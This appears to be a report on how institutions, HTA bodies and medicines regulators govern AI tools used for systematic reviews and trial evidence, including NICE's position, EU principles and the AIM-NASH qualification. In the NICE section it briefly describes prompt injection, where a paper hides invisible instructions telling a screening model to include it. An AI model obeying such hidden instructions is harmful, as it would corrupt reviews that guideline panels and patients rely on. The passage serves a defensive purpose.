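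| The tool misses four or more of 60 relevant records from recently finished reviews | Stops automatic exclusion and has people screen |
| Two review teams report the same major error | Suspends that function and searches the logs for the pattern |
| The tool keeps far more or fewer records than usual in similar searches | Has people check a sample before work continues |
| New terms let the supplier train models on uploaded papers | Stops uploads and repeats the licensing assessment |

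A tool whose sensitivity was still 98% would set off the second trigger about 3% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 90% would set it off about 86% of the time. Requiring five misses instead would cut false alarms to under 1%, but detection would fall to 73%. If nobody reads the studies a tool excludes, the better detection is worth the extra false alarms. The institution should name someone who can suspend a tool without waiting for a committee to meet.

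The institution can restore a suspended approval if the supplier corrects the fault and the new version passes. It should withdraw approval permanently if the supplier cannot explain the fault or won't provide a stable version. Poor usability can also justify withdrawal. Flemyng advises that a team may stop using a tool if it still makes the work harder after the standard training and support from the supplier.

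### Reopening finished reviews

Suspending a tool protects later reviews but does not correct errors in reviews it has already helped to produce. Suppose an institution discovers that ScreenTool 4.1 tends to exclude papers that report two trials in one abstract. According to the log, 12 reviews used this version, which excluded 48,000 records. A text search finds that 600 of these records have abstracts that mention two trials.

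Two people can independently screen those 600 records in a combined 20 hours, at one minute per decision. If there were no log and the institution had to reread all 48,000, one reader would need 400 hours at 30 seconds per record. The text search may miss some affected records, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest.

Suppose they find nine eligible trials, spread over five reviews. Each team extracts the new data, repeats the meta-analysis and reconsiders the certainty ratings. What follows depends on the effect:

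- If no result changes, the team adds a note to the review describing the fault and the recheck.
- If some numbers change but the conclusions stand, it publishes a correction with the old and new figures.
- If a conclusion or certainty rating changes, it publishes an amended review and directly informs the guideline panels and agencies known to have used the old one.

Direct contact is necessary because a correction in a journal may never reach them, and journals can be slow to publish one, as they were with the fabricated references that Maxim Topaz's team found. The institution should also begin with reviews that support a pending decision. If a panel votes next week on a drug whose apparent benefit could halve when a missing trial is added, that review should come first among the 12.

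Author teams may have no money or time left to recheck a review once it is published. An institution that approves a tool for many teams should therefore set aside funds for rechecks and state in the approval who will do them. If a team kept no log, the institution cannot tell whether the team used the faulty version in its review, and should treat that review as affected until someone has checked it.

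## What health technology assessment bodies and standard setters require

An institution that has approved an AI tool for its own reviews still has to convince the agencies that receive those reviews. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies judge how well a drug, device or procedure works compared with the alternatives, and many also judge whether it is worth its price. A company may use AI to prepare the evidence it submits to an HTA body, and the body may use AI in its own reviews. Rules for one use often don't cover the other.

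The bodies also have different powers. NICE recommends whether England's National Health Service should use a treatment, based partly on cost. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) supports decisions by the country's Federal Joint Committee, as IQWiG's *From commission to result* explains. Canada's Drug Agency advises health system leaders. The European Union's joint clinical assessments cover only relative effectiveness and safety, according to OHE's *One Europe, one assessment?*, so each country still decides its own prices and coverage.

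### NICE's position on AI in submissions

NICE published its position in 2024. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* applies to manufacturers and to external assessment groups, the independent teams that critique companies' evidence. It has four central points:

- AI should augment people and not replace them, with "a capable and informed human in the loop".
- Organisations should declare any use of AI, justify it and report what people contributed. If a more explainable method could be robust, they should present that first.
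- They should validate AI methods technically and externally, and present the results.
- The submitting organisation remains accountable for everything in the submission.

NICE also asks organisations to report the risks they identified and how they reduced them. One risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it processes. For example, a paper could contain invisible instructions for a screening model to include it. Organisations must also check whether they may put copyrighted papers into the tool, who owns the output and whether they may share the output with NICE.

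Most of these points use the word "should". *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) describes position statements as preliminary guidance for methods still in development, unlike NICE's methods manuals. The position sets no minimum sensitivity and does not define adequate validation, so a company can't know in advance whether its test will satisfy the assessors. That is a good reason to follow NICE's advice and discuss its plans early.

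NICE classes AI that estimates treatment effects as higher-risk and expects companies to check the results against other methods. It does not put screening in that category, although a missed trial can change an estimate just as much. In the earlier heart-attack example, omitting one large trial doubled the drug's apparent benefit.

### NICE's plans for its own work

NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, its delivery plan for 2026/27, sets a goal of halving the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. The first test case is the directorate that produces guidance on health technologies such as medical devices. NICE also plans to develop a best-practice framework for AI in evidence generation, synthesis and review by March 2027.

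NICE's work on literature reviews is at an earlier stage. If it obtains copyright approval, it will draft an implementation plan that would allow it to test AI tools on these reviews. The delivery plan does not commit NICE to running those tests in 2026/27.

Faster reviews alone are unlikely to halve the staff time that guidance takes. Suppose a piece of guidance takes 1,000 staff hours, 400 of them spent reviewing evidence. If AI saved three-quarters of the reviewing time, NICE would still need to save another 200 hours on economic modelling, consultation, committee work and editing. This may be why NICE describes the programme as primarily a data and digital transformation. It intends to store guidance in structured components that staff can reuse and update.

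NICE follows a sound procedure when it tests AI for its own work. According to Sonabend-Friend, staff split the data, optimise the model on one part and test it on independent data. They set the measures beforehand, compare the model with people and record the time saved. NICE has not said what result would be good enough for a literature review.

### What the HTA Lab found about generative AI

NICE's HTA Innovation Laboratory has tested AI on economic models, which estimate a treatment's costs and health gains. The usual unit of health gain is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year in full health. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes three tests the lab ran with two specialist companies.

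| Task | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a US model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab to the UK | Value Analytics Labs' own tool | The rebuilt US model gave $360,000 per QALY, against $236,000 in the original. The UK version gave £190,000 to £250,000 |
| Check an asthma model against a 14-item list | OpenAI's o4-mini | It agreed with the human check on 12 items. One other did not apply, and the last exposed a human error |
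| Rebuild a model from a NICE guideline on medicines that can cause dependence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | Total costs and QALYs were off by 23% and 37%, but the conclusions on cost-effectiveness matched |

The asthma test is the most encouraging. The AI reported that the model failed one check, which a person had set up incorrectly. After someone corrected the set-up, the model passed. The lecanemab test is harder to interpret because Value Analytics Labs itself judged the rebuilt model fit for purpose, despite a 53% difference from the original, and found no published UK model suitable for direct comparison.

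The errors in the third test did not change its conclusion, but errors of that size could change the conclusions of other analyses. Suppose an old treatment costs £30,000 and yields 4.2 QALYs, while a new one costs £50,000 and yields 5.0. The new treatment costs £20,000 more for 0.8 extra QALYs, or £25,000 per QALY gained. If a model overstates only the new treatment's total cost by 23%, the cost per QALY gained rises to about £39,400. An agency willing to pay £30,000 per QALY would then reject a treatment it should accept.

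Estima Scientific, the company that ran the third test, attributed most of the deviation to different assumptions rather than coding errors. An economist therefore has to review each assumption, in addition to any check of the code. The AI rebuilt the model in 24 minutes, but the lab did not measure how many hours people spent on any of the three tasks, and it has not determined how much time AI would save in NICE's own processes.

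These models are now old, and GPT-4o, which the lab also tried in the third test, could not complete the task. Current models would probably do better. The lab did not test screening or data extraction, so its results provide little evidence about either. Its report lists 19 early principles for economic modelling, including human oversight at critical stages and rigorous validation of all outputs. NICE intends to add these principles to its position statement.

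The lab suggests a mock appraisal as a next step. For example, an assessment group could critique an AI-assisted submission while the real appraisal proceeds as usual. This would show whether assessors catch AI errors, which testing the tools alone cannot show.

As of October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received a company's economic model built with generative AI. In its 2026/27 plan, NICE says it believes industry is already using AI for several HTA tasks. Assessors may be unable to tell from a finished submission whether AI was used, so they depend on companies to declare it.

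### Germany, Canada and the European Union

IQWiG is cautious about AI in its own reviews. Its *General Methods* (2025) requires two people to select studies independently in a comprehensive search. IQWiG writes that AI for study selection "cannot be ruled out in the future", and would expect evidence of each tool's suitability based on international standards such as RAISE. It already uses validated classifiers to find randomised trials, so its caution is about letting AI judge eligibility, not about machine learning in general.

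IQWiG also evaluates the searches behind company dossiers. For its own drug assessments, it usually asks the manufacturer for an overview of all the studies the manufacturer has conducted. That list could reveal a manufacturer's trial that a screening tool had missed, but it would not reveal a competitor's trial.

Canada's Drug Agency adopts all of NICE's positions in its *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and adds points on ethics and Canadian law. It differs from NICE in that it would allow AI only where users have adequately reduced the risks, rather than only where AI has demonstrable value. The agency also tells users to follow Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act once it is available, but the government confirmed in June 2026 that it is not reviving that bill (Durell, Emery and colleagues, 2026, *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy chooses flexibility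 over rules*). A company should therefore not cite the Act as a standard it has met.

The Canadian agency added guidance in July 2026 on AI that extracts data from sources such as free-text health records. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the agency believes AI should not yet replace established methods that can produce reliable results. The Evidence Base, a trade news site, reports that the guidance also covers validation and the potential effect of extraction errors.

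The EU's joint clinical assessments began in 2025 with advanced therapies and new cancer drugs. They will extend to medicines for rare diseases in 2028 and to all medicines from 2030. By late June 2026, 18 assessments had started and one was complete (Barbuto, 2026, *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*). *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (Cytel, 2026) reports that the member states' coordination group adopted its first principles on AI on 15 July 2026. The European Commission has added them to its list of health publications.

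Under the principles McCool describes in *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use in Joint Clinical Assessment*, companies remain responsible for the whole dossier, and no step should be fully automated without a person ultimately responsible for its quality. The dossier must identify each AI tool by name, version, date, developer and purpose. Companies should mark every output or judgement that AI generated or informed, and keep their prompts in case assessors request them. They need not declare AI used only to correct spelling and grammar.

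| Body | Firm duties | Expected or advised | Left open | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Submitter is accountable and complies with laws and licences | Human involvement, declaration, justification, validation, early discussion | Minimum accuracy | External assessment groups, NICE's teams and committees |
| IQWiG, for its own reviews | Two people select studies independently in comprehensive searches | Proof that any AI selection tool is suitable | When it will accept AI selection | IQWiG's staff |
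| Canada's Drug Agency | As for NICE | As for NICE, plus ethical principles | Minimum accuracy | The agency's reviewers and committees |
| EU joint clinical assessments | Company is accountable, and the dossier identifies each tool | Human oversight, marked AI outputs, saved prompts, a record of any changes to commercial tools | Assessors' own use of AI | Assessors from the member states |

None of these duties guarantees that anyone outside the company repeats the screening. An assessor who receives the tool's name, version and prompts still doesn't know which eligible trials it missed.

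### Reviews for AHRQ and WHO

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) pays outside centres to produce reviews, and awarded five-year contracts to 11 of them in July 2025. According to *Evaluation of AHRQ Evidence-based Practice Center (EPC) Program Reports* (Holmer, 2026), the programme has produced more than 800 reports since 1997. Clinical guidelines have used over 200 of them, and 35 have informed national coverage decisions.

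Each report from AHRQ's centres goes through an internal review of its methods, then outside peer review. Holmer and colleagues collected all 5,024 comments on 25 reports and found that about 600 (12%) concerned methods. Nearly half of the internal reviewers' comments on methods were about ratings of the strength of evidence, and the outside reviewers mostly raised overstated conclusions, evidence ratings and missing clinical perspective. Reviewers who read a finished report are unlikely to notice a wrongly excluded abstract or two swapped columns, so the centres need to check AI outputs before the report reaches either group.

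The World Health Organization also gets many of its reviews from outside teams, and its Guidelines Review Committee examines a guideline's methods before publication. A team that works for WHO or AHRQ should ask for the current terms on AI use in written form before it completes its protocol. If the team works through Cochrane, as the semaglutide reviewers did, Cochrane also requires it to justify and declare its use of AI.

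### The US National Academies' revision

Many American reviewers follow standards that the Institute of Medicine (now part of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine) published in 2011, long before language models could screen abstracts. A committee is now updating them with funding from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which pays for research comparing treatments. The committee's remit includes the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI" and how to balance speed with rigour, according to the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*.

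In April 2026, Thomas and Hair asked the committee to adopt four expectations from RAISE. Reviewers should be responsible for their decision to use AI, show that AI does not compromise the review's rigour, report its use fully and keep it under human oversight. These match the main duties in the joint statement by Cochrane and its partners, so adopting them would spare American teams a second set of rules.

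Thomas and Hair told the committee that the field has no consensus on acceptable performance for AI tools. The agenda of the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) lists a second webinar on 1 May covering evaluation frameworks, implementation and searching.

The project was still in progress in April 2026, and no updated standards appear to have been published since. The committee must also propose a way to incorporate later advances. For AI, this may be more useful than any fixed list of permitted tasks, because a list based on 2026 models would soon be out of date.

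### Whether anyone certifies review tools

The position statements from NICE and Canada's Drug Agency, IQWiG's rules on study selection, and McCool's account of the EU principles contain no list of approved review tools. Under all four, the user must show that a tool is suitable. RAISE and Cochrane's CESAR study do not endorse tools either.

NICE has published 17 pieces of guidance on AI-based medical devices, and Sonabend-Friend lists some of these devices under the heading "Some AI tools approved by NICE". They look for polyps during colonoscopies, assess skin lesions or help doctors read brain scans. This guidance can be confused with approval of AI for reviewing evidence, but NICE's recommendation of a skin-lesion tool does not show that the same company's software can screen abstracts.

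Canada's Drug Agency comes closer to vetting review tools. Mittmann's *Development of an Evaluation Instrument on Artificial Intelligence Search Tools* describes how the agency's information specialists set mandatory and desirable characteristics for AI tools that could help them search for evidence. Other organisations can also use the instrument to choose a tool, but it does not certify tools.

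A certification scheme could still exist outside these bodies. A buyer shown a certificate should ask who issued it, who paid for the test, and which task, version and records the test covered.

### Shared certification or a judgement on each use

Shared certification would avoid a lot of repeated work. Suppose 40 teams want to use the same screening tool. If 2% of abstracts are relevant, each team has to screen 2,950 abstracts to show that the tool has at least 95% sensitivity. At one minute per abstract, that takes 49 hours per team, or almost 2,000 hours in total. One shared test with 300 relevant records would take 250 hours, and the certifier could reuse the records to test each new version.

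A certifier could also insist on information that individual teams struggle to obtain, such as when the developer last changed the prompts. Small teams would benefit most, because they rarely have a statistician to design a test or a lawyer to read the licence.

The main argument against certification is how much a tool's performance varies between reviews. A certificate based on the average recall of Covidence's unreleased exclusion feature would have been accurate, but it would have misled the teams for whom recall fell to 66%. Certification works better for a tool with a narrow, stable task, such as Cochrane's trial classifier, than for a language model whose task changes somewhat with each review's criteria.

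A certificate would also lapse whenever the supplier changed the model or a user changed the prompt. Certification might worsen automation bias if reviewers take it as permission to stop checking. Someone would also have to set a pass mark, and the field has not agreed on one.

Combining independent and local testing would deal with the worst failures at a reasonable cost. An independent body could test each version of a tool on shared, private records and publish the results by type of review. Each team would then run a smaller test with 20 relevant records of its own and reject the tool if it missed more than two.

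| True sensitivity in this review | Chance of passing the small test |
|---:|---:|
| 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 66% | 1.5% |

Finding 20 relevant records requires screening about 1,000 abstracts, which takes 17 hours instead of 49. The small test reliably catches a collapse like the one Covidence saw. But it often passes a tool that misses one study in ten, so it can't replace human screening when a question depends on two or three trials. Agencies could accept the shared results as a company's external validation and still judge whether the tool suited that submission.

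### What to put in a submission that used AI for screening

Suppose a company seeks coverage for an asthma drug and its search returns 6,000 records. One person screens them all, with AI as the second reviewer. This arrangement fits the demand for human involvement, and it lets the company report how the tool performed in the review itself. The submission could contain entries like these, all invented:

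| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | ScreenTool 4.1 by Example Ltd, language model M7, prompt set 12, run on 4 March 2027 |
| Purpose and reason | Second reviewer of titles and abstracts, so that we can update the search every month |
| Human input | One reviewer screened all 6,000 records without seeing the AI's answers. Another settled 240 disagreements. Two people screened every full text independently |
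| External validation | In six unpublished reviews of respiratory drugs, the tool kept 196 of 200 relevant records (98%, 95% confidence interval 95% to 99%) |
| Performance here | Of 40 included trials, the reviewer and the AI both kept 36, the reviewer alone kept one and the AI alone kept three |
| Known risks | The tool can miss abstracts that report two trials. We found 70 such records by text search and a second person screened them |
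| Licences and security | We uploaded only titles and abstracts. Our business licence forbids training on them, and we searched the records for hidden instructions |
| Available on request | All prompts, and both decisions on every record |
| Responsibility | The company's head of evidence synthesis accepts responsibility for the review |

The performance figures allow a rough estimate of how many trials both the human reviewer and the AI missed. The human kept 36 (92%) of the 39 included trials that the AI kept, and found one that the AI missed. If the human was equally good at spotting all the trials that the AI missed, the expected number missed by both is about 0.08. The real number could be higher if they tend to miss the same trials, so the company should also report what it found in reference lists and trial registries.

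An assessor also has reason to check because the company benefits if its review misses a trial that favours a competitor, whether or not anyone intended that. In this example, the reviewer and the AI both kept 210 records and disagreed on 240, so both excluded the other 5,550. If 180 of those excluded records mention a competing drug, two people can screen them in a combined six hours. The assessor can do this only if the company supplies its decisions on every record, so attaching them is better than offering them on request.

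The company should adapt the text for each agency. An EU dossier has to mark the judgements that AI informed, and because the dossier will become public, the company should check that it is allowed to publish everything in it. For Canada, the company should also explain how it addressed the agency's ethical principles. IQWiG's two-person rule applies to IQWiG's own reviews, but a company that expects scrutiny in Germany would be safer with two human screeners and AI as a third. At one minute per record, the second person's screening would take up to 100 hours, which is probably less trouble than defending an AI reviewer to an agency that doesn't yet use one.

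## How medicines regulators approve AI tools for trial evidence

After a single review of the evidence, European and US medicines regulators agreed to accept one clinical trial tool's results from any company that uses it as specified. This is called qualification, a regulator's formal opinion that it can rely on a tool's results in a stated context of use. No agency appears to have done this for a review tool.

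| Decision | What it settles | What someone still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to review authors, such as the joint position statement | The conditions for using AI | That the chosen tool suits this review |
| Qualification | That a regulator will accept the tool's results for one purpose in drug trials | That the trial used the tool as specified and that the drug works |
| Approval as a medical device | That a manufacturer may sell the tool for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis | That its results are good enough to serve as trial evidence |

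### Why pathologists' disagreement matters

The tool, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, formerly NASH). In this disease, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists give each biopsy four scores:

- steatosis, or fat (0 to 3)
- lobular inflammation (0 to 3)
- ballooning, or swollen and damaged cells (0 to 2)
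- fibrosis, or scarring (0 to 4)

The first three add up to an activity score. Trials typically enrol patients who score at least 4, and may count a patient as improved if fibrosis falls by one stage while the activity score gets no worse. A one-point difference can therefore change who enters a trial and whether the drug appears to have helped.

Pathologists often disagree when they score the same liver biopsy. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a study of 678 biopsies by Davison and colleagues, in which pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time and the same activity score 32% of the time.

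Such errors can hide a drug's effect. Suppose a drug truly helps 30% of patients and placebo helps 10%, but pathologists misclassify one patient in five in each group. The measured response rates will be about 38% and 26%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

### How PathAI tested the tool

PathAI, the Boston company that developed AIM-NASH, trained one group of models to mark features on biopsy images and a second group to turn those markings into the four scores. The second group learned from ten liver pathologists. It estimates each pathologist's tendency to score high or low and removes that tendency from its own results. PathAI locked the models after they passed tests on trials it had not used for training, then ran several validation studies.

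| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 607 biopsy samples from three trials | Closer to expert consensus than individual pathologists on ballooning, non-inferior on the other three scores |
| Same slides scanned on three days | About 145 cases | Same score 93% to 96% of the time |
| Same slides scanned at three sites | About 144 cases | Same score 85% to 91% of the time, but only ballooning clearly beat the 85% target |
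| Coloured highlights that show where each feature is | 160 image areas per feature | All passed except ballooning, where the success rate was 87% but the lower confidence limit fell below the required 85% |

Pairs of pathologists in the accuracy study gave the same score only 45% to 70% of the time. The AI was much more consistent than the pathologists, even where it missed its target.

The final study tested how pathologists performed with AIM-NASH on 1,501 biopsies from three trials. Two experts scored each biopsy to set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies without AI, at least three per biopsy, and six used AIM-NASH. PathAI measured agreement with the reference standard by weighted kappa and set the non-inferiority margin at 0.1.

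| Score | Pathologist with AI | AI alone | Pathologists without AI | Gain from AI assistance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

AI assistance helped on the two scores where unassisted pathologists were furthest from the consensus, and made almost no difference on the others. It was also weaker in early disease, where the confidence interval for separating fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest extended to −0.13, beyond the margin. Only 0.9% of the biopsies were stage 0. AIM-NASH was better than individual pathologists at recognising stages 2 and 3 but worse at ruling them out, so a trial using it would probably enrol more patients as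 having those stages.

Comparing AIM-NASH with individual pathologists is a fairly easy test, because in a trial the tool and one pathologist would replace a panel of three. EMA raised this problem, and PathAI compared the tool with a second panel's consensus. AI-assisted scores agreed with the reference slightly less well than the second panel's did, but still within the margin. EMA's announcement makes the stronger claim that AI-assisted readings are less variable than a three-pathologist consensus. PathAI's repeatability tests only weakly support this claim, because they compared the tool with individual pathologists.

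### What the pathologist must do before a score counts

The workflow that EMA accepted has these steps:

1. The pathologist checks that the tissue, stain and scan are good enough to score.
2. The pathologist looks for other abnormalities in the biopsy.
3. The pathologist reviews each of the AI's four scores and can switch on the coloured highlights.
4. If the pathologist's own view is within one point of the AI's score, the pathologist accepts the AI's score.
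5. If they differ by two points or more, the pathologist rejects it and a second pathologist reviews the case. If the two people can't agree, the first one's score is final.

In the final study, pathologists differed from the AI by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the score, and by two points in fewer than 2%. Because their opinions rarely changed the result, the AI performed almost the same with and without them.

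Suppose a pathologist sees stage 3 fibrosis both before and after treatment, while the AI gives stage 3 and then stage 2. The pathologist accepts both AI scores, which are within one point of their own, so the trial counts an improvement that the pathologist did not see.

The rule makes sense because pathologists who could change every score by a point would bring back the disagreement that the tool is meant to reduce. But it also makes agreement between AI-assisted pathologists uninformative. Their kappas were between 0.91 and 1 on a small set of shared slides, largely because they were accepting the same AI scores. EMA advises drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between biopsies scored mainly by AI and those that people rescored.

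### The European and US decisions

EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH on 27 February 2025. The opinion allows companies to use the tool in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials to select patients and measure outcomes, with one central pathologist and one model of slide scanner, the Aperio AT2. The opinion does not replace any approval that the tool needs under European law on medical devices or AI.

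The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed on 8 December 2025. FDA (2025) calls AIM-NASH the first AI drug development tool it has qualified. It based the decision on studies in which AI-assisted pathologists agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Any MASH drug programme can now use the tool and include its results in applications, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. The process took almost six years from PathAI's first meeting with the FDA about the tool in January 2020.

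The FDA makes pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation". If American trials also use the one-point rule, a pathologist will sometimes be responsible for a score they would not have given. In practice, pathologists can mainly reject unusable samples and catch large errors.

PathAI needed a separate decision from each agency. The two agencies now have joint principles on AI in medicines development. RAPS's *DIA* (2026) reports that officials from both said international collaboration is influencing their AI policies.

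#### How AI scoring changes trial results

PathAI also rescored completed trials with AIM-NASH alone. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the original central pathologist found that activity scores improved by at least two points in 56% of patients on the drug and 26% on placebo. With AIM-NASH, the figures were 41% and 19%. The drug's advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 22 but remained statistically significant. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the AIM-NASH scores showed a statistically significant effect that the original reading had not. In one semaglutide trial, they showed a clearer relation between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses.

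The EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions. This is some evidence that the tool doesn't systematically favour drugs, though PathAI rescored only a handful of trials. A result that became significant after rescoring isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows which patients truly improved.

Systematic reviewers should record how each MASH trial scored its biopsies. If one trial used AIM-NASH and another used a central pathologist, the same drug could look several points better in one trial than in the other because of the scoring method alone.

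### What happens if the model changes

The European qualification covers only the locked model. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so the consequences depend on the change:

| Change | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as a low-risk software fix | PathAI assesses and documents it, and every company that used the tool reports it in its drug application |
| Major, such as substantial new training data or a new context of use | PathAI validates the tool again, and EMA may require a new qualification |
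| Many small changes over time | PathAI assesses their combined effect, and EMA may again require a new qualification |
| No change to the model, but worse performance on new slides | PathAI investigates and reports any effect on safety or effectiveness to EMA |

The tool's performance can decline when patients, stains or laboratory procedures change. EMA considers managing such declines an unsolved scientific problem and advises PathAI to set up a system to monitor them.

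US rules for medical devices are more flexible. BioWorld reported that the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer first applying for approval of an AI device sets out future changes to the device and how it will test them. EMA found no established guidance of this kind that it could apply to AIM-NASH when it wrote its opinion.

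### The FDA's framework for judging an AI model

Most AI models used in drug development will never go through qualification. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for assessing the credibility of these models, meaning justified trust in their performance for a particular context of use. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and internal work, such as drafting an application, that doesn't affect patients or the reliability of study results.

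The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the model's risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two invented examples:

| Use of AI | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
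| AI checks how full every vial is, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

A company can reduce an AI tool's influence on a decision by adding independent evidence, but only if that evidence could change the decision. Adding evidence doesn't change the consequence of a wrong answer. AIM-NASH has high influence in practice, even though a pathologist reviews every score, because the review rarely changes the score.

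The guidance was still a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*), and no final version appears to have followed by early December. In July, though, the FDA's drug centre listed AI among the topics of its planned guidance (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Even a final version would be a recommendation, so companies could use another approach that meets the law.

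#### Applying the seven steps

Suppose a company tests a heart drug and hospitals report 600 suspected heart attacks among the participants. The company wants an AI model to read the hospital records and decide which were real.

| Step | In this trial |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which of the 600 events were heart attacks? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model decides from the hospital records, and no cardiologist reviews its decisions |
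| 3. Assess the risk | Influence is high because there is no other evidence. Consequence is high because a wrong count could lead to approval of an ineffective drug. The risk is therefore high |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | The company describes the model, its data and its training. It sets a test on 300 known heart attacks from earlier trials and allows at most eight misses |
| 5. Carry out the plan | The company runs the locked model on the test records |
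| 6. Document the results and any departures from the plan | The model missed 11, and the company had to replace 14 unreadable records |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | It is not adequate for this use |

The FDA encourages companies to discuss the third and fourth steps with it before testing. After the failed test, this company could have two cardiologists judge all 600 events independently and use the AI only to flag possible mistakes. That would reduce the model's influence to low and its risk to medium.

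A test on earlier trials can also miss errors that the new drug causes. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, and 100 people on the drug and 120 on placebo have real heart attacks, a reduction of 17%. If the model misses 10% in each group, it counts 90 and 108, and the reduction is still 17%. But if the drug alters a blood test that the model relies on, the model might miss 20% of the heart attacks in the drug group. It would then count 80 and 108, and the reduction would appear to be 26%. The plan should therefore include a check of events from both groups by cardiologists who don't know who took the drug.

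### AI in the regulators' own reviews

The FDA also uses AI to assess the applications it receives. Its assistant, Elsa, is a large language model that helps staff with tasks such as writing and summarising reports (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In December 2025 the agency announced plans for AI agents to support premarket reviews, inspections and administrative work. It now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order (FDA, 2026).

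Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who introduced Elsa, has left, as have the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of AI across the agency were unclear.

No measured error rate for Elsa appears to be public, so outsiders can't judge how closely staff need to check its summaries. Elsa is meant to support reviewers, and the officials who sign a review remain responsible for it, including any passage Elsa drafted. A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer compared that passage with the company's data. The draft credibility guidance doesn't cover reviewers' use of Elsa, because it is addressed to companies and other outside parties.

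### What evidence synthesis could borrow

Organisations that test review tools should also test the AI alone, as PathAI did and Cochrane's CESAR study does. Without that result, a reader of the AIM-NASH study might have attributed much of the tool's accuracy to the pathologists' supervision. Organisations could also follow EMA in publishing the targets a tool missed as well as those it met. A buyer would not learn about AIM-NASH's weakness in early fibrosis from a certificate that said only "qualified".

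The rest of this approval model is harder to apply to evidence reviews. AIM-NASH scores the same four features on the same scales in every trial. Among review tools, only those with a similarly fixed task, such as Cochrane's trial classifier, are good candidates for this kind of approval. Screening also has no equivalent of a one-point difference in score, because a study is either included or excluded.

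Qualification is a poor fit for general-purpose language models because the supplier would probably have withdrawn the tested version by the end of a six-year assessment. An agency could instead qualify the kind of shared test proposed earlier for review tools, by approving its records, scoring method and pass mark. It would then need to reassess only the test, when the records no longer resembled current research.
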